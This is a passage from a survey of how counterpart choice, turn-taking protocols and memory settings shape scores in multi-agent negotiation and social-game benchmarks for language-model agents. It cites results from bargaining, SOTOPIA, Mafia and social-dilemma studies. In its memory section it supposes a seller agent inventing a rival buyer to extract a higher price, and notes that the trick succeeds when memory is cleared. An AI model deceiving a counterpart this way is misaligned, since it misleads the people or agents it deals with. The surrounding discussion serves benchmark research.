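The ranking of the buyers is fairly stable across sellers. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro take the top two places against every seller, and Gemini 2.5 Flash always comes last. DeepSeek-V3 does better than GPT-4.1 against four of the five sellers but worse against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so which of them ranks third overall depends on how often each seller appears.

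Leaving self-play out of the averages would introduce another bias. GPT-4.1 would then move ahead of DeepSeek-V3, by 32.8% to 31.7%. But DeepSeek-V3 is the easiest seller, and it would be the only buyer that never faces that seller. Agents being compared should face the same counterparts, which means either including the self-play results or using counterparts that are not being ranked.

The study did not include human counterparts, and it covers only one good at one price, with the seller always naming a price first. Its results are strong evidence that opponents can matter this much, but weaker evidence of how much they matter for current models.

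A small difference in price can be a much larger share of the surplus. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than buyers in evenly matched pairs. On an $80 chair with a $20 surplus, that is $1.60, or 8% of the surplus.

#### A partner absent from training

Bergemann and colleagues tested their trained small models against GPT-4.1, the opponent in the last stage of training, and o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B as buyer captured 22.4% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 and 11.2% from o3-mini. After learning from examples of another model bargaining with itself, it captured 40.8% from GPT-4.1 and 36.1% from o3-mini, so the improvement extended to o3-mini.

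Before training, o3-mini was already the harder opponent, and the gap narrowed from 11 points to under 5 after training. Without the untrained results, the lower score against o3-mini would look like a failure to generalize.

Unfamiliar opponents can also reveal new mistakes. Over the course of training, the share of impossible negotiations in which Qwen3-8B accepted a losing deal as a seller rose from 4% to 6.5% against o3-mini. Against GPT-4.1, its training opponent, the share was 4% both before training and at the end, so a benchmark with only that opponent would not have shown the rise. The final rates amount to 26 losing deals in 400 episodes against o3-mini and 16 in 400 against GPT-4.1, so chance could explain the difference.

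### Strong partners can raise scores or lower them

A strong seller makes a buyer's task harder, but in many social scenarios a capable partner makes it easier. *SocialRL* tests small models with four partners, before and after training in long conversations. The scores below are the percentage of social goals each agent achieved in SOTOPIA-style scenarios, as rated by a model judge.

| Agent | With Qwen2.5-7B | With Qwen3-8B | With Qwen3.5-35B |
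|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.5 | 38.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 43.3 | 45.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B, trained | 42.4 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |

The fourth partner was GPT-5.5. When paired with a copy of itself, GPT-5.5 achieved 78.9% of its goals, almost 22 percentage points more than with Qwen2.5-7B. Reporting only the self-play figure would greatly overstate how well it does with a weak partner.

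Changing the partner can have as large an effect as training. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.6% with Qwen3.5-35B as its partner, slightly more than the 43.3% the trained version scored with Qwen2.5-7B. If two laboratories had each reported one of these scores, a reader who didn't check the partners could conclude that the training was useless. With the partner held constant, training added 7 to 12 points in each of these three columns.

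Averages also hide differences between agents. The trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B agents both average 52.3% over the four partners. The Qwen agent scores higher when the partner is Qwen2.5-7B, and the Gemma agent scores higher with the two larger Qwen models as partners. These gaps are small, but a user who knows which partner the agent will meet would want to see them.

The developers trained and tested their models with the same four partners, so these scores don't measure performance with unfamiliar partners. Using several partners protects against relying too heavily on any one of them. Testing with a partner left out of training would provide evidence about performance with unfamiliar ones.

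In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model by having it play every participant in a conversation. Many SOTOPIA scenarios give the two sides opposing goals, so one copy's gain is the other's loss, and self-play scores can't rise steadily even with perfect training. They therefore tested the trained model in 100 conversations with the model it had started from. The trained model did better than the starting model, and also better than a rival trained model did with that same partner. This shows progress over the starting point, but it is weak evidence about how the model would do with other partners, since the starting model talks in much the same way.

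### Partners who communicate badly

Most models write clear, polite messages, which makes them unusually easy to talk to. In the SocialVeil experiments, Xuan and colleagues impaired the partner's communication and left the scored agent's instructions unchanged. GPT-4o-mini played the impaired partner in three ways. A vague partner used unclear pronouns and placeholder words. A partner with a mismatched cultural style might say "We'll think about it" and mean no. An emotional partner expressed feelings instead of the facts the task needed. Xuan and colleagues ran 180 episodes for each impairment and another 180 with an ordinary partner. A model judge scored goal completion from 0 to 10.

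| Scored agent | Ordinary partner | Vague | Cultural mismatch | Emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.73 | 6.81 | 6.45 | 6.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.60 | 5.61 | 5.35 | 5.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.48 | 5.99 | 5.71 | 5.47 |
| Mistral-8B | 6.83 | 3.91 | 5.31 | 4.48 |

Three of the agents score within 0.25 points of one another with an ordinary partner. When the partner is vague, Qwen3-4B loses 0.92 points, GPT-4o-mini loses 1.99 and Mistral-8B loses 2.92, so Mistral-8B depended much more on clear messages than its ordinary score suggested. GPT-4o-mini also falls behind Qwen2.5-7B in all three impaired conditions. Those reversals are no larger than about 0.4 points, and the reported uncertainty on each score is between 0.2 and 0.3, so they are worth noticing only because they are consistent across conditions.

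Xuan and colleagues told the agents to ask clarifying questions and to paraphrase what they had heard, but this had little effect. Training on successful conversations brought steady but limited gains.

Part of the loss may be unavoidable. The impaired partner is instructed to block understanding in ways such as withholding confirmation, so even a very skilled agent might not get a clear answer. Testing experienced human mediators with the same partner would help estimate the best achievable score. Without that estimate, the results are better for comparing agents than for measuring how far each falls short.

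### People and simulated users

People who read the SocialVeil conversations named the type of barrier correctly about 68% of the time, and their ratings agreed fairly closely with the automatic ones, with a correlation of about 0.80. This shows that the impairments are recognizable, but finding out whether a real person who speaks vaguely would lower an agent's score by the same amount requires putting real people in the partner's place.

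*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with human ones on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model normally plays the customer. The human customers were recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Compared with people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. These opposite errors can partly cancel in an average, so a simulator may appear accurate overall while being wrong about both groups of tasks.

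Counterparts that earn similar totals can also behave differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. People and language models earned similar total surpluses within their own groups, but the language models tended to trade more conservatively. An agent that does well with cautious models may therefore do worse with people.

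A simulator meant to represent a particular person also has to know what that person wants. In the book-trading study, Anthropic had each agent chat with its owner for five minutes, then compared how the two would rank pairs of books. They agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers call this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and they found that missing information about the owners limited the market more than poor trading did. The agents were representatives, not test users, but a simulated customer built from an equally short profile would have to guess at much the same things.

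#### Checking a simulator against people

A useful check on a simulator is to run at least two agents with both simulated users and real people. Suppose agent A succeeds in 80% of episodes with simulated users and 60% with people, while B succeeds in 75% and 70%. The simulator overstates A's success rate by 20 points and B's by only 5, so A scores higher with simulated users even though B does better with people. If it had overstated both by 20 points, the success rates would have been wrong but the ranking right. Testing only one agent can't distinguish these cases.

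The check needs more human episodes than many studies collect. With 100 independent episodes, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The difference between two such agents has a standard error of about 7 points, so a study could easily miss a real gap of 10 points. With 400 episodes each, the standard error of the difference falls to about 3.5 points. Researchers can get by with fewer episodes if they give both agents the same tasks and focus on those where the simulator seems least reliable.

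If testing with people is too expensive to do routinely, a benchmark can use the simulator for every test and repeat the human check when the simulator or the type of agent changes. Until the simulator has passed such a check, the score supports a claim about simulated users only.

### A fixed core and held-out partners

One drawback of this variety is that scores from different laboratories can't be compared if each chooses its own counterparts. A single standard counterpart would solve that problem, but developers would soon learn its habits, and a high score would be less and less useful for predicting how an agent would do with others.

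A benchmark can provide both kinds of evidence by using two groups of counterparts. The core group never changes and could be, for example, four open-weight models with fixed prompts and settings, plus two scripts. Every agent meets each core counterpart equally often. The second group is held out so that developers can't train with those counterparts or tune their prompts to them. The benchmark reports the average for each group separately, along with the result for the hardest counterpart. With 100 scenarios, two castings, six core counterparts, four held-out ones and three repeats, this takes 6,000 episodes per agent.

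*PieArena* argues that competitive cross-play is harder to game than a fixed exam and harder to saturate, because the opponents improve along with the agents. That is a good reason to keep adding opponents, but the ranking then changes whenever the pool does, and an agent can fall in it without getting any worse. Results against the fixed core show whether the agent itself has changed.

Organizers have to replace held-out partners once developers have learned about them. They can then publish the old partners so that others can rerun the earlier tests. To compare old scores with new ones, they can test several reference agents with both groups. If the reference agents average 60 with the old partners and 52 with the new, the new group is about 8 points harder, and a new agent that scores 55 would probably have scored about 63 with the old partners.

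This adjustment works only if the change of partner affects different agents about equally. The effects were similar in the Yale negotiations, where each of the five buyers lost between 25 and 30 points when o3 replaced DeepSeek-V3 as the seller. In SocialVeil, however, replacing an ordinary partner with a vague one lowered one agent's score three times as much as another's. Organizers should therefore check how much the effect varies among the reference agents before adjusting any scores. If it varies widely, they should rerun the older agents with the new partners.

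## Turn-taking: who may speak, and when

The turn protocol, the rule for who may speak when, determines how much of a group an agent hears before it speaks, from nobody if it goes first to everyone else if it goes last. Two laboratories with different protocols can therefore run different tests even if they give an agent the same counterparts with the same prompts.

Suppose three buyers want the chair and the seller will take the best offer. A good result shows different things under different turn-taking rules, even when the buyers' limits are the same. In a fixed order, the third buyer can simply offer a dollar more than the others. If all three offer at once, each has to guess what the others will pay. If anyone can speak at any time, a buyer may do best by staying quiet until the others have finished.

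### Six protocols

| Protocol | What an agent has seen when it commits to a message | Who decides that it speaks | Skills tested or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | Everything so far, including earlier messages in this round | The seating order | Tests replying; removes timing and interrupting |
| Random order | The same, from a position that changes each round | Chance | As in a fixed rotation |
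| Simultaneous messages | Only messages from earlier rounds | Nobody, since all speak | Tests independent judgment; removes replying within a round |
| Bidding for the floor | Everything so far | The highest bidder wins the turn | Tests when to press for a turn or hold back; removes interrupting |
| Moderator | Everything so far | A program, a model or a person | Removes most of the timing |
| Asynchronous chat | Whatever had arrived when it began to write | The agent | Tests timing, silence and breaking in, but also speed |

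In a fixed rotation, the harness calls the agents in the same order every round and adds each reply to the history before calling the next agent. This takes one call per agent per round, so if the total number of calls is fixed, each agent gets fewer turns as the group grows, as *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) points out. A rotation tests whether an agent knows when to stay silent only if the agent can pass, as it can in SOTOPIA. Designers also have to distinguish deliberate silence from technical failure. For example, in the Werewolf games of *Game Arena* (2026), a model forfeits its turn if the software repeatedly fails to read its replies.

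A random order keeps any one agent from always going first. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a track that works this way in AIWolfDial, an international Werewolf contest for AI agents. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) draws a random starting speaker for each discussion but keeps the order within rounds fixed, and acknowledges that sequence effects may remain. If four agents speak in the cycle A, B, C, D, then B speaks right after A in the first round unless B starts. This happens three times out of four, compared with one time in four if all orders were equally likely. B's results could therefore depend heavily on how persuasive A is.

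In a simultaneous protocol, every agent writes before seeing anyone else's message from that round. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) also describes a version in which an extra model summarizes each round for everyone. Simultaneous messages remove the speaking order within a round, but nobody can answer a question until the next round, and offers can cross. If the buyer offers $82 just as the seller offers to take $78, the harness needs a rule for setting the price. The next prompt also has to list the messages in some order. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) cites an experiment in which the viewpoints listed later had more influence, so shuffling the list for each reader would be sensible.

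A moderator reads the conversation and picks the next speaker. In *Shaping Opinion* (2026), software scores the eligible agents after each utterance and lets the one with the highest score speak next. The moderator affects the results much as a counterpart does, since a model that rarely gets to speak has little chance to persuade anyone. The report should therefore include the moderator's version and settings.

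A protocol can also restrict who may speak. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), assistants with private calendars schedule meetings. Those outside a meeting can help only after a message reaches them, so an assistant that doesn't think to contact them goes without their help.

### Mafia with 8 to 100 players

*Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of protocols. It analyzes 7,416 games of Mafia, a hidden-role game much like Werewolf, with 8 to 100 agents per game.

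The mafia are hidden among the citizens and know one another, while the citizens know only their own roles. Each day, every living player can make one public statement of up to 80 words, and then they all vote at once. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns which side that player was on and how each player voted. Each night, the mafia remove one citizen. The citizens win when no mafia are left, and the mafia win when they outnumber the citizens.

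Huang and Xiao compared three protocols. In broadcast games, all players wrote their statements at the same time and then read one another's. In sequential games, they spoke one at a time around a circle, with a random starting seat and direction each day, and each player saw the earlier statements. Silent games had no statements. Nearly all the comparisons used the same role assignments under each protocol, so a lucky assignment could not favor one protocol.

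#### An exact baseline

If m of the n living players are mafia, a vote that ignores all evidence removes a mafia member with probability m/n. That is about 11% with 5 mafia among 46 players and 25% with 4 among 16. Raw hit rates are therefore hard to compare between games, or even between days of one game, because m and n change as players leave. Huang and Xiao instead measure the shift from the blind rate on the log-odds scale:

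log(q / (1 − q)) = log(m / (n − m)) + θ

Here q is the probability that the group's vote hits a mafia member. A θ of 0 means the group votes no better than chance, and a positive θ favors the town. A θ of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises the hit rate from 11% to about 20% in the first example and from 25% to 40% in the second. Even a small shift matters in a large game, because 46 players can hold up to 23 votes.

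Silent groups did worse than the blind-voting rate in six of nine compositions (combinations of group size and number of mafia). Even without talking, the mafia could coordinate by watching the published votes and could choose whom to remove at night. Huang and Xiao therefore measure the value of talking as the difference in θ between protocols rather than the distance from the blind-voting rate.

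#### Broadcast, turns and silence

Broadcast groups did better than silent ones in all nine compositions, which ranged from 8 to 46 players. The gain in θ was between 0.35 and 1.05. With 46 players and 5 mafia, the gain was 0.62 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.81). In that composition, the town won 70% of the broadcast games and 29% of the silent ones.

Taking turns removed most of this gain. Sequential groups did worse than broadcast groups in seven of the nine compositions, and better than silent groups in only three. This loss needs explaining because sequential groups made as many statements as broadcast groups, and most of their players knew more when they spoke.

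The first games suggest that speaking in sequence helps the mafia because they can listen first and copy the citizens. In broadcast games, 91% of citizens opened by saying they were citizens, but only 30% of the mafia did. A missing claim was therefore a clue, and the first vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, compared with about four expected from random voting. In sequential games, only 2% of the mafia claimed to be citizens when nobody before them had, but 39% did after three others had. The first vote hit a mafia member in only 1 of 23 sequential games.

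This is a cascade, in which each statement makes similar ones more likely and the group learns less from each new one. Across all the sequential games, the chance that a citizen claimed to be a citizen rose from 0.5% to 41% once another player had made the same claim.

Landslide votes, in which one player received at least three quarters of the votes, were about equally common in both formats, occurring on 13.8% of days in sequential games and 13.3% in broadcast games. But these landslides hit the mafia at 2.53 times the blind rate in broadcast games and only 1.08 times in sequential ones. Agreement was good evidence when players had written independently, but almost no evidence when they had heard one another first. Huang and Xiao attribute about two fifths of the sequential groups' loss of accuracy to landslides, although they treat this as an association and not a proven cause.

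#### Limited reading

Under broadcast, every player has to read every statement, so the amount of reading grows with the group. With 100 players, a full game would not have fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Huang and Xiao therefore also ran games in which each player read a random sample of 8 or 12 statements a day.

With 46 players, these groups seemed to do somewhat better than silent ones, but the difference could be due to chance. With 70 players and 6 mafia, groups that read eight statements did worse than silent ones, by 0.47 in θ. Groups that read twelve also had a lower θ, though not reliably, and won 18 of 40 games to the silent groups' 16. The value of limited talk fell by about 0.7 between 46 and 70 players for both sample sizes. Each condition used a single line of groups, so these results show that limited talk can hurt but don't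 establish a maximum useful group size.

#### Inherited strategy notes

After each game, every agent saw the full list of roles and rewrote its private strategy notes. Each set of notes went to a player in the next game, who got a new random role. Some lines of groups continued in this way for 60 generations.

The useful clue from the first games soon disappeared. By the second or third generation, the share of citizens announcing their role in broadcast games had fallen from 91% to 21%. The first vote's hit rate fell from 3.0 times the blind rate to 1.7 times, and later to 1.2 times.

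To isolate the effect of the notes, Huang and Xiao stopped the rewriting and gave different notes to groups playing the same 40 castings, with 16 players and 3 mafia. Broadcast groups with blank notes won 31 of the 40 games and had a θ of 1.36. Notes from the 60th generation, which drew on sixty games of experience, made groups worse at finding the mafia. They lowered θ by 1.37 if they came from broadcast games and by 1.25 if they came from silent ones. The drop was clear for five of the six sets of notes.

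The notes suppressed the claims whether or not the notes mentioned claims, so any long set of notes in the prompt may change how the model plays. Broadcast already had an advantage over silence in the first games, so that advantage doesn't depend on notes.

#### How far the results extend

Nearly all the players were copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with extended reasoning turned off. Other models may not share its habit of announcing that it is a citizen, and a stronger model might give less weight to copied claims. In the only test with another model, Claude Sonnet 5 played the mafia in 30 games against a Haiku town, and the town's win rate fell by 22 percentage points. That test didn't compare protocols. A software fault affected 549 games, but broadcast still did better than silence in all nine compositions after excluding those games.

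Broadcast does not always perform better. Huang and Xiao cite an earlier study of cooperative evaluation, ChatEval, in which speaking one by one, speaking simultaneously and exchanging summaries reached similar peak accuracy. Copying is probably more harmful in Mafia than in cooperative evaluation because some Mafia players want to hide among the others.

### The effect of going first

In the sequential Mafia games, 49% of later statements named the day's first speaker, compared with 18% in broadcast games. First speakers lost the vote 1.66 times as often as they would have if speaking order made no difference, even though most of them were citizens.

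Speaking first is an advantage in debates over factual questions. Xu and colleagues had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker model take turns answering multiple-choice questions for four rounds, then took the majority answer as the group's. They tested ten combinations of models on four question sets. When the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the group adopted one side's answer, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Speaking first may draw attention in both settings, which helps a speaker who wants others to adopt an answer but hurts one who wants to avoid suspicion.

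The same change in order had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which was 68.8% with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last. Speaking order therefore affects a benchmark that scores influence more than one that scores correct answers. Personas can also change the effect of speaking order. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last raised its influence by almost 10 percentage points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) also found that the opening agent in a two-party debate won more often than chance, whichever side it argued.

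#### Opening offers

The evidence on whether making the first offer helps in negotiation is mixed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 2,160 negotiations over supply contracts in which copies of the same model played both sides. Buyers received 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did. Who went first explained almost none of the variation in the split. By contrast, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a lower average price for a camera when the buyer went first. The parties in the supply negotiations had access to the production cost and the retail price, so they may have relied less on the first offer.

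Who makes the first offer is a separate question from how high that offer is. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two copies of GPT-4o negotiating the sale of an apartment. When the seller opened at $2,550, it settled at $2,150, and when it opened at $2,850, it settled at $2,400. The reasoning model o1 resisted high openings better and got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 selected cases. These models are old, but the distinction still matters for design. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept its characteristic pattern of concessions when its scripted counterpart opened. A benchmark should therefore vary who opens and, if it uses scripts, how ambitious the first offer is.

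#### The first proposal in a market

Speed can determine who goes first when several sellers answer the same buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents contact restaurants' agents, receive proposals as they arrive, and pay for one. The customers' agents tended to accept early proposals. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for booking agents, describes the effect as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. It treats a model's choices as preferences only if the model passes a check for this bias.

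A restaurant's agent could thus lose a sale because its provider's servers were slow. If the benchmark isn't meant to measure speed, the harness can hold proposals until a deadline and then show them in random order.

### Deciding when to speak

*Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) introduced a simple way to test whether an agent can choose when to speak, which none of the protocols compared so far does. Before each turn in an eight-player game, every player bids from 0 (wants to listen) to 4 (has to answer someone), and the highest bidder speaks. In a tie, players mentioned in the previous turn have a better chance of speaking.

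In one game, a villager with the power to check roles exposed a Werewolf. Both Werewolves bid 4 for a chance to defend themselves, while the other players bid 0 or 2. Overall, about 40% of the bids from players who had just been mentioned were 4s, partly because the scale describes a 4 as meaning that someone has addressed the player directly. GPT-4 spoke more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro in both roles and did worse, but ten games between them are too few to tell whether talking less helped.

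Bidding is a weak test of restraint if high bids carry no penalty. *Even More Deception* (2026) still uses the 0–4 scale without a budget, so a player can bid 4 every time. WOLF (Agarwal et al.) uses a 0–10 scale and reduces the later influence of players who often overbid.

#### Asynchronous games with people

Group chats have no turns to bid for. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) studied this setting in 21 games of Mafia with 64 people in total. Each game had 7 to 12 players, one of which was an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

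The agent repeatedly read the chat and decided whether to wait or send a message. To send one, it called the model again to write it, then waited about one second per word to imitate typing. Messages that arrived in the meantime didn't change what it was about to post, so it could answer a point the group had already dropped, as people do in busy chats.

The agent sent 4.28 messages per daytime phase, and people sent 4.54. The similar rates are weaker evidence of good timing than they seem, because the prompt urged the agent to talk more when it fell below an equal share of the messages and less when it rose above one. The agent's messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people's. It won about as often as people did in both roles.

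After each game, the human players correctly identified the agent 59.6% of the time. A random guess among the other players would have been right only about 15% of the time, so the agent was fairly easy to spot, although Eckhaus and colleagues present the result as a sign that people struggled to detect it. The most talkative player was especially likely to lose the vote, which supports their view that how much a player talks matters in this game.

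#### Thinking of something worth saying

The scheduler in *Time to Talk* decides whether to speak before the agent has written a message. Tanaka and colleagues reverse this order in a system for AIWolfDial's "anytime" track, in which each agent can post up to four messages during a ten-minute discussion.

When a new message arrives, or after ten seconds of silence, the agent generates several thoughts and rates how worthwhile each would be to say, from 1 to 5. It always answers if someone has addressed it. If anyone may speak next, it speaks when a thought rates at least 4.0. If another player is expected to answer, it needs a rating of at least 4.3. Quick reactions can occasionally bypass these thresholds so that the agent doesn't stay silent for too long.

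Ten people watched replays of 60 games, half of them played by a simpler system that looked only at whose turn it seemed to be. The new system had higher average ratings on all six questions, including 3.9 out of 7 for the timing of speech and silence, compared with 3.3 for the simpler system, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When asked to choose, four people preferred the simpler system, three preferred the new one and three had no preference.

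Viewers complained that agents in the new system often failed to answer questions. Tanaka and colleagues suspect that delay is the cause, since each decision takes five model calls instead of two. In an asynchronous benchmark, slow software can therefore be mistaken for poor judgment about when to speak. If speed isn't being tested, running the agents on a simulated clock with the same delay for every model would remove much of this problem.

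The new system also changed what the agents said, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of timing. Tanaka and colleagues propose keeping the messages the same and changing only their timing. That would show whether viewers notice better timing, but testing whether it helps agents win games requires leaving the other players free to respond.

### What a fixed rotation can show

A fixed rotation is reasonable for the two-party chair sale, where offers and replies naturally alternate, as long as each side opens in half the episodes. In a group, a fixed rotation can show whether an agent uses what it has heard, answers objections and defends a good answer against the majority. Comparisons between agents are fair only if each agent speaks from every position equally often, or if the order is random, as in the Impostor Game.

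A rotation can't show whether an agent would get a chance to speak among talkative colleagues, leave a question to someone better informed, or interrupt before the group acts on a mistake. It also hides the harm of talking too much, because everyone gets the same number of turns. An agent that does well in a rotation may still dominate a group chat or barely speak in it. To test these abilities, a benchmark needs either asynchronous play or a bidding system in which agents give up something of value to speak.

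Agreement in a rotation is also hard to interpret, since later speakers may be following earlier ones. Designers can check for this with the hybrid protocols described in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), which alternate between independent and sequential phases. Suppose 50% of agents choose the same option when they first answer independently, and 80% do after a round of speaking in turn. If the groups' accuracy also rises, the agents probably learned from one another; otherwise, the extra agreement isn't evidence that they reasoned well together.

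## Memory: what carries over within and between episodes

A language model carries over from one call to the next only what the harness includes in its prompt, so the designers decide what an agent remembers, whether or not they do so deliberately. An agent that speaks last, for example, benefits from hearing the others only if their messages are still in its prompt.

A transcript is the word-for-word record of the current episode. Notes are shorter, either a summary or a few passages that a search selected as relevant. Records carried between episodes let one sale affect the next, and can be transcripts, notes or facts such as the last price paid. Each kind of memory needs the same five settings.

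| Setting | Transcript of the episode | Summaries or retrieved notes | Records between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Everything so far, or the last few messages | A word limit, or a number of passages | How many past episodes |
| Who writes it | The harness | The agent or another model | The harness, the agent or past partners |
| Who can read it | Whoever heard the messages | Usually its owner only | One agent, both parties or everyone |
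| Are partners identifiable? | Usually, by name | Only if the notes keep the names | By a lasting name or number, or not at all |
| When it resets | At the end of the episode | At the end of the episode or later | After a set number of episodes, or with a new partner |

Benchmarks vary widely in what they let agents remember. In the six-party negotiation over a building project, agents saw only the last six messages. In *Momento* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that meet the same user over several sessions, the simulated user and the assistant share one memory. In the Mafia games, only private notes passed from one game to the next, and groups with sixty generations of notes did worse than groups with none.

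### The same buyer every month

Suppose the seller sells a chair to the same buyer every month for five months, and the limits stay at $70 and $90. In the first month, the seller invents a rival buyer, gets $88 and scores 0.9. If the harness clears the buyer's memory after each sale, the trick works every time and the seller scores 4.5 in total. A buyer who remembers may notice that the rival never existed and refuse to pay more than $76 from then on. The seller then scores 0.3 in each remaining month, for a total of 2.1. An honest seller who settles at $80 each month scores 2.5 with or without memory.

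The reset rule therefore determines which seller looks better. With memory, the two sellers are tied after three sales, and the honest one is ahead from the fourth sale on.

A benchmark that clears memory after every episode measures how well an agent handles first meetings, however many episodes it runs. That is the right test for an agent that will meet each customer once. Claims about long-term relationships need evidence from episodes where memory carries over, because agents can then adapt to a particular partner, build reputations and hold grudges. *DyadMem* (2026) makes the related point that two assistants serving the same user may need to behave differently because they have different histories with that user.

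Remembering a fact is also different from acting on it. *DyadMem* notes that widely used long-term-memory benchmarks commonly score answers to questions about past conversations. A seller could correctly answer that the buyer paid $88 last month and still repeat the same trick.

### Forty episodes with one partner

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested how models behave over a long relationship. It took pairs of characters from SOTOPIA and put each pair through 40 consecutive episodes. The scenarios suited the pair's relationship, and GPT-4 wrote most of them. The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1, which are all now old.

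Goel and Zhu compared two kinds of memory. The simple kind gave each agent the full record of every earlier episode, including its scenario and goals. The advanced kind replaced each record with a summary of 200 to 300 words, covering what happened, the negotiating tactics either side used and what the agent had learned about the other character.

When agents had full records of earlier episodes, goal completion and believability fell over the chain for all three models, most steeply for GPT-4o. Agents confused their own identity with their partner's and pursued goals from earlier scenarios. When they had summaries instead, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 stayed close to the maximum on both measures, and Llama-3.1's scores fell less than with full records. People who played one of the characters opposite a model kept high scores throughout.

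The scoring probably makes the fall in believability look steeper than it is. Goel and Zhu found that their judge, GPT-4, missed faults late in the chain, so they added a checklist of eight failures, such as repeating sentences or stalling. Each failure takes 5 points off a score out of 10, so two failures bring any score to zero. For each item on the checklist, one person checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 78 to 90 of them.

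High scores with summaries are also weak evidence that the agents learned from earlier episodes because, as Goel and Zhu acknowledge, an agent could do almost perfectly on these chains by treating every scenario as new. They therefore wrote five harder scenarios that build on earlier ones. In one, a character wants a friend on the opposing team to reveal a trivia answer, after an earlier episode in which their positions were reversed.

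| Agent in the harder scenarios | Believability (0–10) | Goal completion (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Gemini-1.5, summaries | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1, summaries | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.2, summaries | 8.2 | 6.7 |

The models' goal scores dropped sharply when these scenarios began, while people's did not. The first row is the most useful because it shows what an agent can achieve with no past. Memory added only one point for GPT-4o. Some of the drop probably occurred because the two characters in these scenarios often want opposite things. People may have kept their scores partly because the model playing the other character gave in.

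The transcripts give better evidence that people used what they remembered. In episode 2, a model's character offered one player pizza in return for getting to choose the film, and proposed that they take turns choosing. The player made the same two offers in episode 32 and got the film. Another player learned that a friend, played by the model, was a busy graphic designer. When that player later needed to borrow $3,000, they offered to help the friend with the drawings and got $2,000, while the friend usually offered about $500.

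Summary length also affected performance, with GPT-4o doing best with 300-word summaries, worse with 50 words and worst with 1,000. Describing the method only as "summary memory" therefore leaves out a setting that can change the score.

### How far back an agent can see

Full records differ from summaries in content as well as length. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied only how many past rounds of decisions agents could see, from 0 to 80. In each run, two or three copies of a model played up to 500 rounds of one of four social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to be selfish although everyone would do better if all cooperated.

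| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4% | 51.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0.0% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, public goods game | 65.6% | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

A longer history lowered the cooperation rate in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the public goods game, where players decide whether to pay into a common pot, GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-7B look equally cooperative with two rounds of history, but their cooperation rates are 46 points apart with 80 rounds, so testing only one history length would miss this change.

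The drop in cooperation seems to come from the content of the history. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way. With an 80-round window, one selfish move stays in view for 80 rounds and can keep triggering retaliation.

Benchmarks should also report the counterpart's memory. When Liu and colleagues paired a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw 80 rounds of history with one that saw two, the agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. The study used open models, several of them small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current frontier models.

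### Recognizing a past partner

A seller can hold a grudge against a buyer only if it recognizes that buyer when they meet again. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) deliberately prevented this in *SODE*. Five agents played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting (acting selfishly) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each episode, every pair played one match of ten rounds. The agents saw the current match in full, but their history of earlier episodes was anonymous, so they could not link a current partner to a past one.

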